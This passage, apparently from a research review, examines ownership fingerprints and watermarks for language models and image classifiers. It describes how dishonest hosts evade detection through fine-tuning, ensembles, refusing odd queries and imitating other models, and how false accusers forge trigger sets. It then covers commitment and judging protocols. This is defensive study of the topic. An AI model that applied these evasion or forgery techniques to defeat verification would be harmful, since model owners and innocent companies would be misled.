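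Two other papers provide less direct evidence. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran LLMmap on 22 suspect models, and LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for only five, with an AUC of about 0.70. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses LeaFBench's procedure but replaces its models with ones that also accept images, so it can't confirm the original scores.

### Planted marks after ordinary changes

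LeaFBench doesn't cover planted marks, some of which survive ordinary changes much better than fingerprints do. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used three schemes to plant secret questions and answers in models. Every planted answer survived when they fine-tuned the marked models on a general instruction dataset. Merging a marked model with an unmarked one usually preserved the mark too, although an equal mix erased it completely in one case.

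*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for its own marks, most of which survived both quantisation and fine-tuning on general or medical conversations.

Fu and colleagues tested only merges in which the marked model made up 40% to 60% of the mix. The tests in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) range from 10% to 90%, which is more useful to an owner who can't know what proportions a host chose.

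### Hosts that try to escape

A host that wants to avoid detection can do more than fine-tune. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten schemes, including one that Nasery helped design, against such a host. The host has the model's weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the owner's secret questions. It also has no other model of the same quality, since otherwise it would have little reason to steal one.

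They found four general weaknesses:

- Many schemes accept only the exact planted answer, so a small change in the reply makes the check fail.
- A model that has memorised an answer is unusually confident in it, which can give the answer away.
- Questions that come from an automatic search often look nothing like a customer's, so a host can recognise and refuse them.
- Some marks leave statistical traces in ordinary replies, from which a host can partly work out the mark.

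The table shows the share of the owner's checks that failed against a host exploiting these weaknesses.

| Evidence | Schemes | Failed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Planted answers | Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, Perinucleus, ImF, FPEdit | 100% |
| Planted facts about invented novels | EditMF | 94% |
| Prompts from an automatic search | ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | 100% |
| Statistical pattern in answers on one subject | domain-specific watermark | 65% |

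Evading detection only slightly reduced the copied model's usefulness, which Nasery and colleagues measured on four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, science and general knowledge. The model usually lost less than 5% of its original score, and at worst about 10%. Refusing strange questions had almost no effect on the scores.

Some of the 100% figures depend on a strict matching rule. When the owner accepted the planted answer anywhere in the reply, the failure rate was 95% for Chain & Hash and about 90% for FPEdit.

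A copy that fails most checks can still be identified if the owner asks enough questions, but not if it fails every check. With the domain-specific watermark, an answer passes if its statistical pattern would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and 35% of the evading model's answers still passed. Suppose the owner asks 20 questions and requires at least four passes. If the answers are independent, the test would identify such a copy about 96% of the time and wrongly flag an innocent model about once in 23,000 trials.

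### Several models answering together

Fu and colleagues studied a host that combines the outputs of three models into one answer, a setup called an *ensemble*. Only one of the three has learned any given planted answer, so the combined answer tends to follow the other two. With one way of combining the models, every check failed for all three schemes. With the other, the average failure rate was 98% for Instructional Fingerprinting, 100% for Chain & Hash and 78% for ImF. ImF probably did better because its planted answers look more like normal ones.

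Accuracy on six standard tasks usually stayed the same or improved, because the models could correct each other's mistakes. But the host has to run three models instead of one. It also needs two other models of similar ability to the stolen one, which the host in Nasery and colleagues' study didn't have. These could easily be found among open models if the stolen model is small, but perhaps not if it is one of the world's best.

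Neither study shows how well tests that compare general behaviour, such as SetPrint or Stemma, would work against these hosts. LeaFBench includes two simple evasion methods, rewriting the question with a small model and adding noise to the output probabilities. They affected the four black-box tests about as much as a role-play prompt did. A host that knew which test to expect could probably evade it more effectively.

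### More forgiving tests and their price

Nasery and colleagues give designers four recommendations. The secret questions should look like ordinary users' questions, and the expected answers should not stand out in the model's probabilities. A match should not depend on exact wording. A host that discovers one secret question or answer should not be able to work out the others.

Looser matching makes evasion harder. Against Instructional Fingerprinting, a very slight change to the reply made every check fail under the strict rule. When the owner looked only for the secret word, the same change made about 50% of checks fail on one model and 70% on another. The host could still make every check fail, but only by interfering more heavily with the model's replies. For EditMF, the owner can also ask each question in four ways and accept one correct answer. This reduced the failure rate to about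 70% on a Llama model, but it remained near 95% on a Qwen model.

A looser matching rule increases the risk of accusing an innocent host. Wu and colleagues point out that unrelated models share public knowledge and may therefore give the same answer to a natural question. For Chain & Hash, which requires two matches in ten questions, the cautious estimate was one false positive in about 1,500 trials. If a looser rule raised an innocent model's chance of matching each question from 1/256 to 2%, the rate would rise to one in 62. Requiring three matches would lower it to about one in 1,160, but a copy would then have to retain three planted answers to be detected.

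Sun and colleagues avoid fixed answers with PROSE, which checks replies to ordinary questions for certain sentence structures. This should deal with the first three weaknesses fairly well, but Sun and colleagues assume that the host doesn't know which structures the owner chose. The fourth weakness could still matter, because a host that holds the weights can study as many of the model's replies as it likes.

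Stemma also uses ordinary questions, but most of them come from a single public collection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a host could train its model to behave differently on such questions, but they did not test this. They suggest drawing on several collections or writing private questions. The owner would have to send those questions to the host to use them, so it might need a new set for each later test.

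## Can someone claim a model that was never taken from them?

A dishonest claimant can deliberately exploit the resemblance between independent models that leads to accidental accusations, in three main ways. In an *ambiguity attack*, someone who holds a finished model looks for inputs that pass for a watermark in it. In *overwriting*, a thief plants a second watermark in a stolen model. In a *false claim*, as Liu and colleagues use the term, the accuser prepares evidence before the innocent model exists.

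| | What the claimant needs | When the claimant makes the evidence | Does the real developer's timestamp settle the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity attack | access to the disputed model | after the model exists | yes |
| Overwriting | the disputed model's weights | after the model exists | yes |
| False claim | its own model and similar data | before the model exists | no, because the accuser's date is earlier |

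### Finding a watermark that nobody planted

Any classifier that makes mistakes can supply a fake watermark. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) describes a marked CIFAR-10 network that was 91.03% accurate, so it should have misclassified about 900 of the 10,000 standard test pictures. Anyone with a copy of the network could collect 100 of those pictures, record its wrong labels, and present them as a trigger set with a perfect match rate.

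Fan and colleagues forged their triggers more systematically. They chose photographs and labels at random, then adjusted a faint layer of noise on each photograph until the network gave the assigned label, without changing the network's weights. The network gave the assigned label for every forged trigger and every genuine one, and the two were hard to tell apart by eye. The forgery took about 100 seconds and used none of the original training data.

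The forged mark was also at least as durable as the real one. After Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the network for two other image collections, it matched 25.0% and 43.6% of the genuine triggers, compared with 27.8% and 46.8% of the forged ones. Surviving fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a mark is genuine.

Fan and colleagues also offer a proof that forgery is always possible if a network's accuracy doesn't depend on the trigger set presented to the judge. A forger can change the inputs and not the weights, so the network stays as accurate as before. The proof establishes that the forger is free to search for such inputs, but the evidence that a search will bring the error below the judge's limit comes from the experiment.

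Their remedy was a secret "passport" that the network needs to work accurately. Liu and colleagues report that other researchers later found substitute passports that kept the accuracy high.

A timestamp is a simpler defence. The forger needs the finished model, so a developer who registered the model before release will have the earlier date. But Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamp when they wrote.

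### Planting a second mark

If a thief tries to overwrite the owner's mark, the stolen model may carry both marks, and both claimants can then pass the test. Adi and colleagues found that the thief's mark was more fragile, but a judge can't rely on that. Dates are more useful here too, because the thief could mark the model only after obtaining it.

Overwriting is easy with openly downloadable language models because anyone can fine-tune them. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) acknowledges that someone could use its method to mark a model they do not own and then claim it. It argues that a claimant would normally need further proof, such as records of the training data or computation. The added mark also appears in the altered copy, and perhaps in models made from that copy, but not in models that other people derived from the original download.

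### Evidence that is older than the suspect model

An accuser can make a false claim without knowing anything about the model they will accuse. They train their own classifier for a common task, then search for altered pictures that other classifiers will also get wrong. To find these pictures, they can train several independent models and look for changes that mislead all of them. Lukas and colleagues also used independent models in their search for conferrable examples, but to avoid pictures that fooled those models.

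The accuser then registers its model and trigger set. Some time later, another company trains a classifier for the same task, and the accuser asks for a test. All four of the judge's checks succeed:

1. The accuser's model gives the expected answers, because the accuser built the pictures around it.
2. The innocent model gives many of the same answers, because the pictures transfer.
3. The commitment opens correctly, because the accuser has changed nothing since registering.
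4. The accuser's date is earlier than the innocent company's.

The usual calculation assumes that the owner picked the pictures first and then drew the labels at random, without regard to how any model would answer. Random labels no longer protect an innocent company if the accuser instead fits the pictures to the labels, or records whichever wrong labels the altered pictures produce. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, an innocent ten-class model matched about 94 of 100 such triggers. The probability of this would be below $10^{-85}$ with honestly drawn labels, so a judge who applied the formula would wrongly see overwhelming proof of copying.

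Some schemes add conditions to the evidence, but a false accuser can meet them. DAWN, for instance, computes each wrong label from a secret key and a coarse summary of the picture, so the accuser can alter the picture slightly without changing the label. More than 88% of the altered pictures kept the same summary, and the accuser could discard the rest.

### Six schemes and a commercial service

Liu and colleagues tested false claims against six schemes, using 100 pictures in each trigger set. Five are abstract-image marks, EWE, DAWN, conferrable examples and dataset inference. The sixth is a *blind watermark*, which uses a trained encoder to make triggers that look almost identical to ordinary pictures. Its designers intended the encoder to prevent forgery, because a forger would not have it.

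Liu and colleagues trained both the accuser's model and the innocent one on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes of ImageNet. In the hardest version of the test, the two models had different architectures and learned from separate parts of the data. The third innocent model was the one behind Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features. Liu and colleagues did not know its architecture or training data, and they built the evidence against it using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

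The table shows the innocent model's match rate in per cent, with the mixed and extracted thresholds in brackets. For dataset inference, the figures are instead a rescaled difference between private and public pictures.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 94.3 (29.0; 48.0) | 72.6 (23.5; 32.0) | 68.4 (42.4; 59.0) |
| EWE | 69.3 (32.9; 64.0) | 87.6 (37.5; 63.0) | 68.0 (2.9; 2.0) |
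| Blind watermark | 94.3 (61.5; 100) | 72.6 (65.0; 100) | 68.4 (55.5; 56.0) |
| DAWN | 69.3 (38.5; 76.0) | 87.6 (42.5; 82.0) | 68.0 (26.0; 45.0) |
| Conferrable examples | 94.3 (57.5; 87.0) | 72.6 (30.0; 46.0) | 68.4 (28.5; 36.0) |
| Dataset inference | 100 (81.4; 72.8) | 100 (69.6; 62.6) | 99.9 (14.1; 8.2) |

The innocent models exceeded both the mixed and independent thresholds in all 18 cases. Liu and colleagues write that only the blind watermark withstood false claims at the extracted threshold, which is usually the strictest, but their figures differ slightly from this. The blind watermark withstood false claims on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not against Rekognition. DAWN also withstood them on CIFAR-10, where the innocent model's match rate was 69.3%, below the threshold of 76.0%. When the two models had learned from the same data, the match rate rose to 78.3% and DAWN failed.

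The blind watermark's extracted threshold was 100% in both cases where it held, which makes its success less impressive. The protocol requires a match rate *above* the threshold, so read literally, it would also reject every honest claim. Even if the judge accepted a perfect score, a thief could escape by making one answer in 100 fail to match.

The 68% result on Rekognition is weaker evidence of transfer than 94% with ten classes, because with only two possible labels, random guessing would match half the time. It is still striking, because the researchers had so little to work with and a good commercial service should rarely choose the wrong label for a clear photograph.

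When the accuser's evidence was honest, dataset inference gave Amazon's Rekognition a score of 0.0, suggesting that Amazon had not trained it on CelebA. The score rose to 99.9 when the accuser altered its "private" pictures so that they lay farther from its own model's decision boundary, which also moved them farther from Rekognition's.

An accuser doesn't need a highly accurate model either. On CIFAR-10, a source model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to beat the mixed thresholds of all six schemes against an innocent model with 86.3% accuracy. Preparing a trigger set took 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the comparison models. The accuser could use the same set against every later model for that task.

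An innocent company can make its model harder to claim through adversarial training, which reduced the CIFAR-10 match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%. That was still above the mixed threshold for abstract images. The training also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and Liu and colleagues put the extra training time at 3 to 30 times the usual amount. Adversarial training is also an awkward defence because it helps thieves hide copies from conferrable examples and dataset inference.

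### Is stopping false claims as hard as stopping adversarial examples?

Liu and colleagues argue that it is, which would be bad news, since preventing transferable adversarial examples is an open problem. Their argument has four steps:

1. The judge accepts a claim if the suspect model gives enough of the expected answers.
2. The judge checks the answers and the dates, but not how the accuser made the inputs.
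3. Transferable adversarial examples make independent models give answers that the accuser can know in advance.
4. An accuser who can make enough of these examples can therefore win against an independent model.

The second step describes current schemes but need not apply to all schemes. A judge who created the trigger set, or first tested it on other independent models, could reject many false claims even though adversarial examples would still exist. Liu and colleagues propose such checks themselves, so their argument is about judges who let the accuser choose the queries unsupervised.

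The third step depends on the accuser's data. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments, the accuser's model and the suspect model learned from the same kind of data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an accuser might fail against a valuable model trained on rare or private data, because the accuser could not train a similar model. A hospital's scans, for example, are harder to get than public photographs. The experiment with Rekognition suggests that an accuser can succeed without knowing the suspect model's training data, at least for a common task like recognising faces.

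The conclusion is too optimistic in one respect, because even a perfect defence against adversarial examples would not prevent some false claims. Frontier Stitching, for example, expects *correct* labels, so an accuser can submit pictures that every good classifier gets right.

### When the test compares outputs

Some fingerprints have no expected labels. They instead compare how the owner's model $F$ and the suspect model $S$ respond to a set of test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. If $f$ extracts the features to be compared and $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how far apart they are, the judge declares the suspect model derived when

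$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{dist}\big(f[F(x_i)],\,f[S(x_i)]\big)\le\tau .$$

Shao and colleagues showed in *FIT-Print* how an accuser could exploit this rule with unusually easy pictures. They altered pictures to make the accuser's model more confident of the right answer. This also made other competent models more confident, so all the models' outputs became more similar.

They tried this on three comparison methods, SAC, ModelDiff and Zest, using pictures of dog breeds and flowers. ModelDiff compares how a model's output changes between pairs of inputs, and Zest compares which parts of an input most affect each model's output. The table gives average distances from the owner's model.

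| Method and pictures | Independent models, before | Independent models, after | Reused models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| Zest, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Zest, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

The attack clearly worked on ModelDiff, where independent models ended up closer to the owner's model than real copies were. On Zest, it removed most of the gap between the two groups. It hardly affected SAC, which was already unreliable on the dog pictures. Averages also don't show how many innocent models would fall below a particular threshold. Still, Shao and colleagues used one of the simplest ways to alter a picture, and a determined accuser could probably do better.

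### Choosing the answer in advance

Shao and colleagues blame the weakness on these tests letting the accuser choose any inputs on which two models agree, without specifying what the responses will be. Their method, FIT-Print, requires the owner to register a target message, which in the main experiments was a small picture of a file and a pen, stored as 256 bits. The owner alters the test images until its own model's responses encode the message.

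One version, FIT-ModelDiff, reads each bit from a picture and a slightly altered copy. It measures the similarity of the model's two outputs from 0 to 1. The bit is 1 if the similarity is at least 0.924, and −1 otherwise. The other version, FIT-LIME, covers different parts of a picture and measures how uncertain the model becomes. Each part gives one bit, depending on whether showing it raises or lowers the uncertainty.

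The judge then counts the bits that differ from the target. If an innocent model's bits were like coin flips, about half of them would be wrong. For a message of $k$ bits, the threshold $\tau$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{d=0}^{\lfloor\tau k\rfloor}\binom{k}{d}\Big(\frac12\Big)^k\le\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the permitted false positive rate. With 256 bits and a rate of one in a billion, $\tau$ is 0.316, so the suspect model may get up to 80 bits wrong.

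Both versions, FIT-ModelDiff and FIT-LIME, identified all 48 reused models and flagged none in 144 comparisons with independent models. IPGuard flagged 30.6% of the same comparisons and SAC flagged 39.6%. Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest accuser who included independent models in the search, as in Liu and colleagues' attack. The error rates of other independent models barely changed and stayed above the threshold. The fingerprint also survived overwriting. When a thief fine-tuned a copy towards a different message, the share of wrong bits rose only from 4.7% to 5.1% for FIT-ModelDiff and from 0% to 1.6% for FIT-LIME.

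These results are good but not a guarantee, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof. Their calculation relies on the coin-flip assumption, which is slightly off even in their main experiments, where independent models got about 57% of FIT-ModelDiff's bits wrong on average. The assumption fails badly when the service returns only labels, because independent models then got just 36.9% of those bits wrong. If each bit had that chance of being wrong independently of the others, about 3.5% of innocent models would fall below the threshold, instead of one in a billion. Shao and colleagues observed no false positives in this setting, but the safety margin is small.

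Another weakness is that the accuser can choose the message. In FIT-ModelDiff, a pair of identical pictures gives a 1 for every model, because the two outputs are the same. The judge tolerates 80 errors in 256 bits, so an accuser who used only identical pairs could match any model to a message with 176 or more ones. A judge would therefore have to inspect the pictures and insist on a message with roughly equal numbers of ones and zeros, preferably drawn at random.

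*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents FIT-Print as a response to false claims, but Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, argue that examples aimed at a chosen answer can still transfer, though less easily. Liu and colleagues' results partly support this. Pictures aimed at a particular wrong label transferred less well than others on CIFAR-10 (69.3% against 94.3%), but better on ImageNet (87.6% against 72.6%). A single label is much easier to aim for than a 256-bit message, so these figures do not show that FIT-Print would fail.

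### False claims against language models

No one appears to have published a demonstration of a deliberate false claim against a test that uses only a language model's text output. The nearest examples concern tests that use the models' internals. Zhang, Xu and Zheng attacked HuRef, which can combine a model's weights with a sample input to produce a fingerprint. They searched for an input that would give two unrelated models, Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, similar fingerprints. After 100 rounds, the similarity had risen from 28% to 95%.

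This search used both models, so it resembles an ambiguity attack more than a false claim prepared in advance. A judge could defeat it by requiring an earlier commitment to the input.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng also tested REEF, which compares models' internal activity. Llama2-7B's similarity to seven unrelated models was between 0.19 and 0.24 with one set of questions and between 0.59 and 0.68 with another, so an accuser could choose the set that made an innocent model look more like a copy. But the published scores for real derivatives of Llama2-7B were all above 0.92, so choosing the questions might not be enough for a false claim to succeed.

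The lack of an attack on black-box tests may only mean that few people have tried. Most designers guard against a dishonest host and assume that the owner is honest. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), which plants secret answers in a language model, addresses only a host that alters the model or blocks suspicious questions. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption of an honest owner and a dishonest host in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*. Their test measures the probability that the owner's model and several reference models each assign to the suspect model's replies. A trained network then judges whether the suspect is closer to the owner's model than to the references.

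At a 3% false positive rate, Yang and colleagues' test identified between 54% and 100% of the copies, depending on the owner's model. But the owner selects the reference models and trains the network. In Nikolić and colleagues' similar test, an unintentionally poor choice of control models led to many wrong accusations, so a dishonest accuser could presumably choose such models deliberately.

Some language-model tests already have the weakness that false claims exploit. For example, independent models sometimes produce TRAP's expected strings even though nobody is trying to make them. Wu and colleagues allow for such transfer in their analysis by limiting how far an independent model may shift towards the expected answer, but this helps only if the accuser keeps to the limit.

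Multiple-choice tests could be even easier to abuse. Stemma's selection of questions roughly halved an unrelated model's agreement with the owner's model. An accuser could remove this protection for innocent models by skipping the selection, and could probably raise the agreement further by looking for common mistakes.

Language models also follow instructions, unlike classifiers, so an accuser can simply ask an innocent model to produce a particular string. A judge would notice an open request, but might not recognise one hidden in the gibberish that an automatic search produces. Tests that use such prompts would therefore need to check that the prompt doesn't make unrelated models produce the string too.

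### Passing for somebody else's model

A host can also cause a misleading match by changing its own model. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied services that advertise a strong language model but secretly run a cheaper one. Customers can use fingerprint tests to check which model they are getting. The researchers fine-tuned weak models to imitate the stronger ones on the kinds of question used in these tests.

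The three tests were LLMmap, MET and a classifier of ordinary writing style. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each test accepted the weak model as the strong one, before and after fine-tuning.

| Weak model and the model it imitated | LLMmap | Writing style | MET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12.0 → 95.0 | 7.2 → 58.5 | 6.7 → 23.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4.0 → 76.0 | 7.4 → 71.3 | 33.3 → 40.0 |
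| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6.0 → 80.0 | 28.8 → 64.0 | 43.3 → 60.0 |
| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.7 → 95.2 | 0.0 → 33.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 0.0 → 6.0 | 1.1 → 96.7 | 0.0 → 6.7 |

LLMmap recognised the real Gemma model in 92% of trials and accepted the disguised one slightly more often. The disguise did not make the small model more capable. It scored 38.1% on a general knowledge test, almost the same as before, while the larger model scored 58.7%.

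Zhang and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests why this is possible. A small change to a weak model can't make it behave like a stronger one on every input, but it only has to work on the test questions, which is easier when they are all alike. The host in their experiments knew what kind of questions to expect and how the replies would be scored, but not the exact questions.

Imitating a model from another family was much harder on two of the three tests. The Gemma model posing as Qwen2 passed the style test 95% of the time but never passed LLMmap, which a judge who used several tests would have noticed. But the host can prepare for several tests at once. One version of the disguised Phi-3 model passed LLMmap in 77% of trials, the style test in 51% and MET in 53%.

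In an ownership dispute, a host has no reason to imitate its accuser's model. But a thief might want a stolen model to look like a different one, such as an open model with a permissive licence. A test that names the closest known model could identify the wrong ancestor. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this kind of disguise, but their results suggest that it would be difficult if the two models came from different families.

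These results also show that two models can match strongly without sharing weights, so a strong match does not prove that weights were stolen. The disguised models had learned from the stronger models' replies, so they count as derived in the broad sense, but only a narrow part of their behaviour came from those replies.

Most fingerprint tests compare the suspect model with a model that the accuser supplies, so a dishonest accuser might train a model to imitate an innocent company's service and then allege that the service is the copy. To rule this out, the judge needs a commitment to the accuser's weights made before the service became available.

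## How can a third party check a claim without trusting either side?

In the simplest procedure, the accuser gives the judge a list of inputs and expected outputs, and the judge counts how many of those outputs the suspect model produces. An accuser can cheat by querying the suspect model first and writing the list from its answers.

### Fixing the evidence at a date

*From Bits to Beliefs* introduces SIMPRINT, a language-model watermark that would be especially easy to fake in this way. The owner asks 192 questions, each with two reasonable answers. A secret key determines which answer counts as 0 and which as 1, and the resulting bits spell out an eight-character identifier, with some redundancy to correct errors. If accusers could choose the key after seeing the answers, they could make any model's answers spell any identifier. For example, if the model answers "tea" and "north" and the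 accuser needs the bits 1 and 0, the accuser declares that "tea" means 1 and "north" means 0.

SIMPRINT therefore requires the owner to commit to the key and the identifier by registering a cryptographic hash of them before releasing the model.

Szyller and colleagues worked out a fuller procedure for DAWN, which alters a few of a service's answers. The owner posts a hash of its model on a dated public board, such as a blockchain. It later posts a hash of each customer's altered answers, linked to the model's hash. To accuse a host, the owner gives the judge the model and one customer's list in confidence, and the judge checks five things:

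1. The hash of the list is on the board.
2. The hash of the owner's model matches the one linked to the list.
3. The owner posted the model's hash before the list's.
4. The suspect model reproduces enough of the altered answers.
5. The owner's own model gives different answers to the same inputs.

The fifth check applies only to DAWN, which leaves the owner's model unmarked. If that model also gave the listed answers, those answers would be normal predictions that other models might share. Liu and colleagues point out that a dishonest accuser could still pass this check by training their own model to classify the doctored pictures correctly.

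A host can contest the verdict by giving its model to the judge in confidence. The judge checks that this model answers the triggers as the service did, then looks for the model's hash on the board. If the host registered its model before the owner registered theirs, the host wins.

Even if every list is dated, an accuser can register many and reveal only one that matches. If an accuser posts 1,000 lists, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of matching a given innocent model by accident, there is a 63% chance that at least one will match. The judge therefore needs to know how many lists the accuser has registered, and should set a stricter threshold if there are many.

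### Deriving the expected answers from a hash

An accuser who can't change the answers later may still choose convenient ones at the start. Chain & Hash, the watermark described in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, removes this choice by computing the expected answers from the questions. The owner writes a list $Q$ of ten questions and a list $R$ of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". The expected reply to question $q_i$ is number $j$ on the list, where

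$$j=\mathrm{Hash}(q_i\,\Vert\,Q\,\Vert\,R)\bmod 256 .$$

The symbol $\Vert$ means that the owner joins the texts together before hashing them, and "mod 256" takes the remainder after division by 256.

In a toy version, the numbers 3, 8 and 14 stand for three questions, and the four possible replies are "Sure" (0), "Absolutely" (1), "Without a doubt" (2) and "That's correct" (3). The toy hash squares a question's number, adds 25, which is the sum of all three question numbers, and divides the result by 4. The remainder is the number of the reply.

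| Question | Calculation | Remainder | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 + 25 = 34 | 2 | Without a doubt |
| 8 | 64 + 25 = 89 | 1 | Absolutely |
| 14 | 196 + 25 = 221 | 1 | Absolutely |

If the owner replaces question 14 with question 15, the sum becomes 26 and the remainders become 3, 2 and 3. All three expected replies change, although two of the questions stay the same. With a real hash function nobody can predict such changes, so an accuser can't adjust one expected reply without changing the others.

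An accuser can still try many sets of questions and keep one that matches by luck. The Chain & Hash paper calculates that the chance of guessing all ten replies is at most $256^{-10}$, or about one in $10^{24}$, and concludes that nobody can forge the mark without fine-tuning the model. But its rule for a verdict requires only two matches out of ten. Suppose an accuser asks an existing model 20 questions and every reply is on the list of 256 possible replies. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of those questions, and each choice gives a new set of expected replies. About one choice in 1,500 will produce at least two matches by luck, so roughly 124 of them would pass as proof of ownership. The accuser can find these without further queries or any fine-tuning.

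A commitment made before the suspect model existed prevents an accuser from searching for questions that fit that particular model. The accuser could still choose questions to which most models reply "Sure" and try different lists of them until the hash assigns "Sure" to two. A judge could stop this by fixing the list of possible replies and adding to the hash a random number that is published only after the owner has committed to the questions. The owner would then plant the assigned answers in their model.

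Requiring more matches would also make forgery harder, but the test would miss more copies. When GPT-4o paraphrased every reply from a marked model, two of the ten planted answers survived. The test requires two matches, so a higher threshold would have missed this model.

### Testing the triggers on innocent models

A false claim based on transferable pictures can pass all these checks, because the accuser prepares the pictures before the innocent model exists. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models for the same task and test them on the trigger set. If the test flags all of them as stolen, the judge rejects the evidence.

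The word "all" makes this rule too lenient. The judge would admit a trigger set that flags nine of the judge's ten models as pirated, even though it would probably lead to verdicts against most innocent hosts. It would be safer to reject a trigger set that flags any of the ten.

Liu and colleagues also note that an accuser who can submit many claims could use the judge's replies to copy the judge's independent models, then search for triggers that don't flag those models but still flag others. The judge would therefore have to limit the number of claims or charge for them, which Liu and colleagues consider reasonable because disputes are rare.

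The test also depends on the dated commitment. Without one, an accuser can query the suspect model directly and make triggers that work only on it. Testing those triggers on the judge's own models would reveal nothing suspicious.

For language models, the judge could rarely afford to train its own controls and would have to use public ones. These may derive from the same earlier model or have been trained on one another's outputs, so ten public models might be much weaker evidence than ten the judge had trained separately.

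The accuser could instead try to prove that it made the triggers correctly by using *verifiable computation*, a cryptographic method for proving that a particular program produced a particular result. Liu and colleagues explain that this would not help with watermarks, because the accuser chooses some pictures before the program runs and could choose doctored ones. The method could work for fingerprints, but the proof would also have to cover the training of the accuser's model, since the accuser could manipulate that instead. They expect this to require a prohibitive amount of computation.

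### Letting the judge make the triggers

An accuser can't doctor triggers that the judge makes. Liu and colleagues consider when this is possible.

| Type of evidence | Can the judge make the triggers? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark with unrelated pictures | yes | before the owner plants them |
| Watermark that depends on the model, such as EWE | yes, once the owner submits its model | before the owner plants them |
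| Fingerprint | yes, from the owner's registered model | when a dispute begins |
| DAWN | no, because they come from customers' queries | – |
| Dataset inference | no, because the accuser can doctor the training data beforehand | – |

With a watermark, the owner has to involve the judge in every model it releases, which is inconvenient because most will never be disputed. A fingerprint only requires the owner to commit to its identity and its model. If a dispute arises, the judge can then make the triggers or check the ones the owner made.

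For DAWN, Liu and colleagues propose that customers sign their queries so that the owner can't alter them later. Signing every query would add a lot of overhead, so customers could periodically sign one hash that covers a batch of queries. But an accuser could still ask a friendly customer to submit doctored pictures. The judge could deter this by punishing the customer who signed them, though Liu and colleagues concede that this may not always be realistic.

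The host can also protect itself through adversarial training, but this works only partly and makes its model less accurate. An accuser can overcome the protection by altering the pictures more strongly, although the judge may then notice. It seems unfair to make innocent companies weaken their products because somebody might accuse them.

### Why a verdict may not be repeatable

Proving ownership once can make the same evidence useless in later cases. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an owner who has to reveal at least one planted question and its answer in a lawsuit. The thief can pass the pair to someone else who holds a copy of the model, and that person can train the copy to stop giving that answer, so the owner's next lawsuit fails. A host that doesn't want to retrain its model can block the question instead.

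The same problem can arise within a single dispute. Suppose a judge's expert finds 80 matches in 100 triggers, and an appeal court asks a second expert to repeat the test. If the host has seen the triggers in the meantime, the second expert may find no matches. The court then can't easily tell whether the first expert made a mistake or the host changed its service.

An owner can plant thousands of questions and use each only once. With PROSE, the method of Sun and colleagues, the owner can instead ask new questions each time and look for the planted habit in the closing sentences of the answers. But to justify the verdict, the owner has to show the judge which sentence patterns it planted. If the patterns leak, the host can rewrite closing sentences to avoid them.

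### Keeping part of the secret outside the model

iSeal, the watermark that Xiong and colleagues propose, is designed for repeated tests. It works like a cipher with two halves:

1. A registration authority chooses a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits and uses it to set up an *encoder*, a small network that turns readable text into a string of meaningless characters.
2. The owner trains its language model to recover the text from the string. The encoder stays with the owner and the authority, so a thief who takes the model doesn't get it.
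3. To test a suspect model, the judge encodes a sentence and sends the result. If the reply is similar enough to the original sentence, the judge concludes that the host stole the model.
4. In the next dispute, the judge uses a different sentence.

The similarity score and an error-correcting code allow for some changes to the reply. Xiong and colleagues report a 100% success rate on 12 models under more than ten kinds of attack. The attacks included attempts to make the model forget a disclosed pair, which quickly defeated two earlier watermarks. Strings made with wrong keys never triggered the watermark, even when the key was nearly right.

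*From Bits to Beliefs* reports much less consistent results for iSeal. Its success rates on three unmodified models were 10%, 90% and 100%, and it fell to zero in every test that merged the marked model with another. The paper proposes a rival method, and its tests may not have used the best settings for iSeal, but a method meant for court should be easier to reproduce.

The encoded strings are also conspicuous, so a host can easily refuse them. The security proof assumes a linear encoder and a thief who has seen only a few pairs. With enough pairs, a thief can generally work out a linear encoder, so the owner probably can't repeat the test indefinitely.

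iSeal also requires the judge and the registration authority to be trustworthy. The authority chooses the key and the test sentences, which stops an accuser from choosing convenient ones, but if the authority leaked the key, a thief could train the mark away.

### Proving a result without showing the evidence

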